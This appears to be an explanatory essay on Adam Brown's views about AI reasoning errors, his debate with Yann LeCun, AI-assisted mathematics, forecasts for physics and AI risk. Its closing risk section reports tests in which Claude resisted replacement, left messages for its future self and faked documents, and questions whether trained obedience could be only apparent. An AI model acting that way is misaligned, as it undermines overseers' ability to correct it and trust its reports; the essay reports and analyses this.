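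Brown reversed the riddle so that the mother dies and the text says outright that the surgeon is the boy's father. The model still gave the stock answer. 机器之心 words that answer as "the other parent", which would be true here, so the model presumably said that the surgeon was the mother. Brown attributed the mistake to a quirk left behind by training. The summary doesn't identify the model, and several of the stronger models of 2025 handled a similar riddle correctly.

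A model can score well on the look-alike questions and still fail the reversed riddle. A look-alike question can usually be solved by the same method as the original, but the reversed riddle closely resembles a very common text and has a different answer, so following the familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer.

Similar mistakes turned up in the 2026 physics audit, long after graduate exams had stopped being difficult for models. Ansari and colleagues describe a question about interference in sodium light that explicitly excluded one wavelength. GPT-5.6 Sol used that wavelength in all four attempts. On another question, in three of four attempts, it copied a minus sign from a paper about a related quantity, where the sign was correct. On a third, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to the fragments' landing places in every attempt. That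 rule applies to the fragments' positions at the same moment, but they can land at different times. In these cases the model could clearly recall the relevant physics but failed to check that it applied.

### The debate with Yann LeCun

LeCun, a Turing Award winner, had just announced that he was leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to start a company. He and Brown met at Pioneer Works, a cultural centre in New York, which released the recording as *Do LLMs Understand?* (2025). The moderator, Janna Levin, asked whether language models understand meaning. According to Thoughtful Technologist's notes on the event, also titled *Do LLMs Understand?*, Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of". LeCun thought the models' understanding was superficial because it has no grounding in the physical world.

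The dispute was partly about what "understanding" means. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa makes the question easier to settle by asking whether a model has a stable but flexible picture of how things work that lets it reason in unfamiliar conditions.

Brown's best evidence was the Olympiad, where the problems were new. The result comes close to passing Vafa's test within competition mathematics, because the system could not have memorised the proofs and independent graders checked them. Brown seems to have overstated the result, however. Thoughtful Technologist and TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?* both report him saying that Google's system beat all but about a dozen people. Luong and Lockhart give no ranking, only that roughly 8 percent of contestants win gold. The Olympiad also doesn't test whether a model understands a falling plate.

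Brown also drew on research into how models work internally. Researchers can freeze a neural network, replay its calculations and change one part to see what happens, which nobody can do with a living brain. He said this work has found that models learning only to predict text developed circuits for mathematics, which are groups of connected parts that carry out a calculation. Memorising sums would be a poor strategy, since there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers alone. A circuit for adding is evidence that a model computes at least some of its answers, but its method may not work for all numbers. The models in Blueshift's parity experiment, for example, had probably learned a way of counting that failed outside their training range. Finding a circuit therefore doesn't settle the argument unless researchers also find where it stops working.

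LeCun first argued that models need far more data than people do. He said a leading model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, which would take a person half a million years to read, while a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Brown replied that final ability matters more than speed of learning. A cat learns to walk in a week and a human baby takes a year, but the cat isn't cleverer. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, played far more games than any grandmaster and became far stronger.

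Brown is right that slow learning doesn't limit what a system can eventually do. But his examples are a weaker guide to other tasks, because a chess program can play itself millions of times at almost no expense, while a robot that had to break a million plates to learn to wash them would be useless. Efficient learning matters much less in mathematics than in housework, because a computer can produce and check many attempts.

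LeCun then compared the text with what a child sees. Reports of the debate disagree about the numbers. TeamDay has him assuming that the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes a second, while the news site The Decoder gives 20. Both give the same total for a four-year-old, about $10^{14}$ bytes. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. At 2 megabytes a second that comes to

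$$5.8\times10^{7} \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

which matches. At 20 megabytes a second the total would be ten times larger. LeCun had used that larger total, $10^{15}$ bytes, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann Lecun* in March 2024, so The Decoder's version may combine an old rate with a new total.

At either rate, the child takes in at least as many bytes as the model, which is a problem for LeCun. The comparison supports his point that vision is a rich source of data, but it undercuts the claim that children learn from far less. If a child needs $10^{14}$ bytes too, only the kind of data differs. Raw bytes are also a crude measure, since what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next. Children born blind still learn how objects behave, although they have touch and hearing to help.

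A language model can list a probability for every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. LeCun's technical objection was that this can't work for video, where the possible futures are "basically an infinite list". A grey image of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about $10^{24,000}$ possible versions.

The number alone doesn't prove much, because a paragraph of text also has far too many possible versions to list, and a language model handles this by choosing one token at a time. In principle a program could do the same with pixels. A more serious problem is that most of the detail in a video, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and unimportant, so predicting all of it wastes computation. LeCun's answer is JEPA, a design that turns a scene into a more abstract description and predicts only how that description will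 change.

JEPA has not yet been shown to learn like a child, either. One version, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. That is more than 60 times what a four-year-old has seen, so LeCun's complaint about inefficiency applies to it too, although it did well at recognising movements and anticipating people's actions. In an interview with the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he described learning from video as much harder than learning from text, which is a weaker claim than saying that prediction fails for video.

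Text does seem to teach models something about the physical world. AcademicJobs reports on a Brown University study (no connection to Adam Brown) that examined the internal states of GPT-2 and two newer models as they read descriptions of events. Those states reflected how plausible people found the events, though this doesn't show that the models could control a hand.

LeCun also said that progress in language models was levelling off, which now looks wrong given what models did in research mathematics over the following year. His complaint about robots has held up better. He pointed out at the debate that no robot could clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher, and Thoughtful Technologist reports that he predicted a language model never will. This is a good test because anyone can check the result, but the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a language model doing the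 job. If a robot used a language model to plan the work and a separate system, trained on video, to move its arms, both men could claim to have been right.

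## Research mathematics, the future of physics and AI risk

In September 2025 Brown's team began working with professional mathematicians on a problem that, unlike those in exams and Olympiads, had no known answer. Brown calls this a centaur collaboration because it combines humans with a language model. Eight months later an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture on its own. Brown draws on both results in his forecasts for physics.

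### The centaur paper

According to 机器之心, one of the mathematicians was a Stanford professor who is president of the American Mathematical Society, a description that fits Ravi Vakil. The paper is almost certainly *The motivic class of the space of genus 0 maps* by Bryan, Elek and colleagues (2026), in which Vakil and his four co-authors thank Brown.

The paper is about flags. In ordinary space, a flag is a line through a fixed point together with a plane that contains the line, and in higher dimensions the nesting continues. Bryan and colleagues studied the ways a flag can vary from place to place when polynomials of given degrees control the change. In two dimensions, a flag is a line, and each way of varying it amounts to a fraction of two polynomials with no common factor. Suppose the only numbers are 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, and the denominator has degree 2. Then there are four possible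 denominators and four possible numerators of lower degree. Of these 16 pairs, 8 have no common factor.

If there are *q* numbers and the degree is *d*, the count is $(q-1)q^{2d-1}$, which gives 8 in the example. The new theorem covers every dimension. If the degrees of the successive layers are positive and strictly ordered, the count is

$$|GL_n(q)|\; q^{D-n^2},$$

where *n* is one less than the dimension, $|GL_n(q)|$ is the number of invertible *n*-by-*n* matrices and *D* is twice the sum of the degrees. The proof builds the flag one layer at a time. At each stage the number of choices is the same whatever the earlier layers were, so the numbers can simply be multiplied. If two degrees are equal, this can fail, and the formula can fail with it.

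Bryan, Elek and Vakil had already conjectured the count and had strong computer evidence for it. They broke the problem into a series of easier cases and gave these to Gemini, Deep Think and FullProof, an unpublished mathematics system that their co-author George Salafatinos built on Gemini. The systems proved some special cases correctly and readably, but couldn't extend the proofs to the full problem, even with those solutions in the prompt. The mathematicians then studied the solutions, picked out intermediate statements they could see how to generalise, and wrote new questions with hints about the strategy. With those hints the systems produced complete proofs, and they later extended the argument to a stronger theorem.

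So people worked out the strategy for the general case by reading the models' special cases. 机器之心's summary of Brown's account doesn't mention this step. It says that the model proposes arguments and the experts choose and steer. It also reports the Stanford professor as saying that he would have been proud of Gemini's insight. Bryan and colleagues are more measured in the paper. They think related work in the training data probably made the problem easier, but they found no source very close to the models' proofs and judged that the contribution included some real innovation.

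Blueshift mainly provided support. The acknowledgements credit Brown, Vinay Ramasesh and others on the team with "supporting, advising and enabling this project", and two of the five authors worked at Google DeepMind during the project.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A finer grid gives more pairs. On a grid of whole-number points, each point far from the edge has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until that distance equals 1 gives about 8*n* pairs.

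Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős reached $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs, where *C* is a constant and $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that, for any fixed δ above zero, the largest possible number of pairs is below $n^{1+\delta}$ once *n* is large enough.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had found arrangements that break this limit. They come from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers. Grid points correspond to Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this system the prime 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has size 1, so adding it to any point moves that point a distance of 1. Each further prime that splits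 this way provides more such moves. Erdős's grids in effect use more and more primes within this one system.

The model used larger and larger number systems instead. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version in which a single prime, 101, splits into ever more factors as the size of the system, *f*, increases. The number of points is then at most $A^f$, and each point has on average at least $B^f$ others at distance 1, where *A* and *B* are fixed and greater than 1. If *n* is the number of points, then

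$$B^f \ge n^{\log B/\log A}.$$

The exponent on the right doesn't shrink as *n* grows, which the conjecture ruled out. If *A* were $10^{10}$ and *B* were 10, for example, each point would have at least $n^{0.1}$ such neighbours on average. However, larger number systems usually bring complications that outweigh the gain. Since the 1960s, number theorists have known how to build an infinite tower of systems that keeps those complications under control, but few expected the towers to matter for points in a plane.

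In the worked example by Alon and colleagues, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about $6\times10^{-38}$. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote that paper, has since raised the excess to 0.014. The best known upper limit on the exponent is still 4/3, from 1984, so the true value remains unknown.

OpenAI's system was a general-purpose model that produced the proof in one go. People then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to improve the presentation, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quoted Daniel Litt, who called it the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself". Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems but didn't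 say how many, so we can't tell from this success how often the model fails.

Brown called the result the first major mathematical breakthrough by a language model and predicted many more. He had no obvious commercial reason to praise a rival's work, which makes his judgement more credible than his praise of Google's own systems. In July he told Patel that people may have missed the answer because they believed the conjecture and tried to prove it, whereas models will work on what looks like a waste of time. Alon and colleagues agree that most experts probably believed the conjecture. In his Perimeter lecture, Brown also suggested that the problem happened to suit language models and that such problems would be solved first. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how models will do on problems that suit them less.

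### What chess suggests about science

Brown bases the forecast in his lecture on a graph of chess computers' playing strength, which has risen steadily for decades. He divides that history into four stages. In the toy stage, people were impressed if a computer found a reasonable move at all. In the tool stage, players used computers for particular jobs, such as calculating endgames or remembering openings. In the centaur stage, a grandmaster and a computer together were stronger than either alone. In the current superhuman stage, a grandmaster can no longer help the computer play better.

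Brown thinks science may follow much the same path. By his description, physics was still in the tool stage in December 2024, when he told Patel that physicists used models mostly to search the literature and as private tutors. He had recently asked one why gravitational-wave detectors use squeezed light, a special quantum form of light, and it explained what he had misunderstood. Mathematics had a centaur paper just over a year later and an autonomous breakthrough within another few months, whereas the centaur stage in chess lasted much longer.

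He draws several other lessons from chess. At equal overall strength, computers were better than people at tactics and search but worse at strategy. Brown sees the same pattern in models that apply known techniques well but are less good at judging which direction to take. Chess programs played their training games so quickly that they needed less time than people to become strong. They also kept improving after they passed the best humans, whose own play improved because they could learn from the machines. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz is gloomier about his colleagues' prospects. "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not," he predicted at a conference session covered by Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*

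Brown acknowledges that mathematics and physics contain far more possibilities than chess, according to Video Highlight. The difference in feedback seems more serious, because the result of a chess game is known within minutes, while a physicist may wait decades to learn whether a theory is right. The steady line on Brown's graph comes from chess, where success is unusually easy to measure.

In the near term, Brown expects experts and models to settle many old questions together. After autonomous AI scientists, he expects something like an "AI Einstein", and he says he can't predict what would follow. He argues that one AI Einstein could soon become billions, because the price of a given level of machine intelligence has fallen quickly. But copies would only speed up the thinking. If experiments take up half of a research project's time, even instant thinking would only double its speed.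 Copies of the same model may also share the same blind spots, which would make a billion of them less useful than a billion different physicists.

### Inventing general relativity

In the December 2024 interview, Brown said that inventing general relativity from the physics of 1900 might be the last thing language models learn to do. He guessed that this would happen "perhaps in 10 years" and thought there would be little left for people to do after that. He said models interpolate, filling gaps between things they have already seen, but at an ever higher level of abstraction. He suggested that at a high enough level, even Einstein's leap might count as interpolation. This is hard to test because almost any discovery looks like interpolation if it is described abstractly enough.

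When Brown returned to the subject in July 2026, he stressed how few facts Einstein needed. One was that nothing travels faster than light. Another was a coincidence in Newton's physics. If an object falls towards a mass *M* at distance *r*, its acceleration *a* follows from

$$m_i\,a = \frac{G M m_g}{r^2},$$

where *G* is a constant, $m_i$ is the mass that resists acceleration and $m_g$ is the mass that gravity pulls on. Nothing in Newton's theory requires the two masses to be equal, but experiments have found them equal to one part in $10^{15}$. They therefore cancel, and a feather and a brick fall together in a vacuum. The same cancellation occurs with the force that seems to push a passenger outwards in a turning car, which exists only because the passenger's body tends to keep going straight. Einstein guessed that gravity was a force of that kind.

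Brown argued that with so few facts to start from, there is only a limited tree of ideas to explore, and many models could explore it at once. One model could treat the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as the crucial clue, for instance, while others tried something else. How well this works depends on the number of options at each step. Ten steps with three options each give 59,049 paths, but ten steps with ten options each give ten billion. The tree for general relativity also looks small partly because physicists now know where to start. Earlier in the interview, Brown had said that choosing the equality of the masses as the clue was part of Einstein's genius.

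A search also needs a way to recognise a good theory, and in 2024 Brown said that physics lacks a reliable one. Anyone with a new sorting algorithm can run it and time it. A computer that came up with special relativity could check that the mathematics was consistent, but it would struggle to identify the theory as important. Even respected professors disagree about which ideas are worth pursuing, and the evidence can take a long time to settle the matter.

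Brown said that a system trained only to fit data would end up with epicycles, the small circles on top of larger ones used by astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Those astronomers had added so many that their model fitted the planets' movements about as well as the early Sun-centred model did. Brown said researchers would therefore have to teach AI models a sense of beauty. It is unclear how they would do that, because beauty, unlike a mathematics problem, has no answer key.

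Experiments could settle more of these questions, but some are impractical. String theory is an attempt to combine gravity with quantum mechanics, and testing it directly could take a particle collider the size of a galaxy. Its supporters therefore rely heavily on mathematical consistency, which can identify the right theory only if very few theories are consistent. Brown said researchers in condensed matter physics, the study of materials such as solids and liquids, often simply have to do the experiment. Particle physics has too few surprises to guide a new theory, because theories from the 1970s predicted its accelerator results so well.

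Einstein's work shows that a search could also give up on a good idea too soon. Before he finished general relativity, he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by half the correct amount. Early expeditions to measure the bending during eclipses failed, one because of clouds and another because the First World War broke out. By the time British astronomers succeeded in 1919, Einstein had corrected the prediction, and they confirmed it. An earlier measurement would have contradicted him, and a program that dropped every idea after one failed test might then have dropped general relativity, although his main idea was right.

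Brown's reply is therefore most convincing where there are few plausible theories or where tests are easy to run. He partly accepts this, saying that fields differ in how many possibilities they have to consider and how much experiment it takes to rule one out. Mathematics is much easier in this respect, because checking a proof requires no experiment.

### Readable and unreadable proofs

Patel asked whether people would be able to understand what AI discovers. Brown mentioned a worry that the mathematician Terence Tao calls "indigestion", which is that models might produce billions of lines of Lean code that certify a theorem without giving any insight into why it is true. Brown thinks this is possible but unlikely. He expects models to become superhuman at explaining as well as proving, and to keep reworking a difficult proof until people can follow it.

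As evidence, Brown said that mathematicians had already learned from machine proofs. After a model proved another of Erdős's conjectures in ordinary mathematical language, a group of mathematicians used the idea in its proof to prove new theorems. Brown also called the unit distance disproof "totally comprehensible". When Patel replied, "To you, perhaps," Brown narrowed the claim to "some mathematicians".

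In the best-documented cases, though, people did much of the explaining. Alon and colleagues worked out a shorter version of the unit distance proof and found part of the original "unnecessarily subtle", because it controlled many primes where one was enough. Bryan and colleagues wrote their own version of the flag proof from scratch, even though they thought some of the machine-written proofs were already very good. Both examples support Brown's claim that people can understand such proofs, but they are weaker evidence that models will make them understandable. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so neither case tests Tao's worry about endless Lean code.

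### Risk and consciousness

Brown's clearest public remarks on risk come from his 2025 debate with LeCun. He warned about agentic misalignment, in which an AI system acting on its own pursues goals that conflict with what people want and may deceive them in the process. According to Thoughtful Technologist, he cited tests by Anthropic in which Claude resisted being replaced, left messages for its future self and faked documents. The tests put Claude in ethical dilemmas, so they are evidence that it can behave this way but don't show how often it would in ordinary use. Brown concluded that more powerful technology calls for more caution, and that developers must train models carefully to obey instructions.

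LeCun thought such fears were exaggerated. According to The Decoder, he argued that language models can't really plan, so they don't pose an existential threat. For more capable systems, he proposed building in fixed goals and guardrails, much as evolution gave people social inhibitions. He saw safety as an engineering problem, like making jet engines reliable, and worried more about a few companies controlling the flow of information.

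His reassurance about current models is weaker now that a model has completed a long, original mathematical argument, which requires planning, though of a different kind from planning actions in the world. His proposal for future systems also assumes that engineers can specify the right goals and make the system keep to them, and much of the worry about misalignment is that they may not be able to. Brown's answer has a similar gap, because if a model can deceive its developers, they need some way to tell whether careful training has made it obedient or only made it look obedient.

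Despite his warning, Brown said a renaissance was more likely than doomsday, and LeCun agreed. Neither account of the debate gives a probability from Brown, so it is unclear whether he considered the risk of doomsday small or substantial.

The moderator also asked whether language models are conscious. LeCun said "absolutely not", while Brown said "probably not, for appropriate definitions of consciousness", according to TeamDay. Brown thinks consciousness depends on how a system processes information, regardless of whether it is made of carbon or silicon, and he said AI could become conscious by about 2036 if progress continues. He also called for "extreme humility" and was scathing about existing theories of consciousness. The date is little more than a guess, because without a good theory it would be hard to tell in 2036 whether he had been right. He hopes studying neural networks will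 also help explain consciousness.

Brown seems to have said little else in public about alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or how governments should regulate AI. Of the nearly 60 remarks of his that Antoine Buteau has collected, only two deal directly with misalignment, both from the debate with LeCun, and none deals with regulation.
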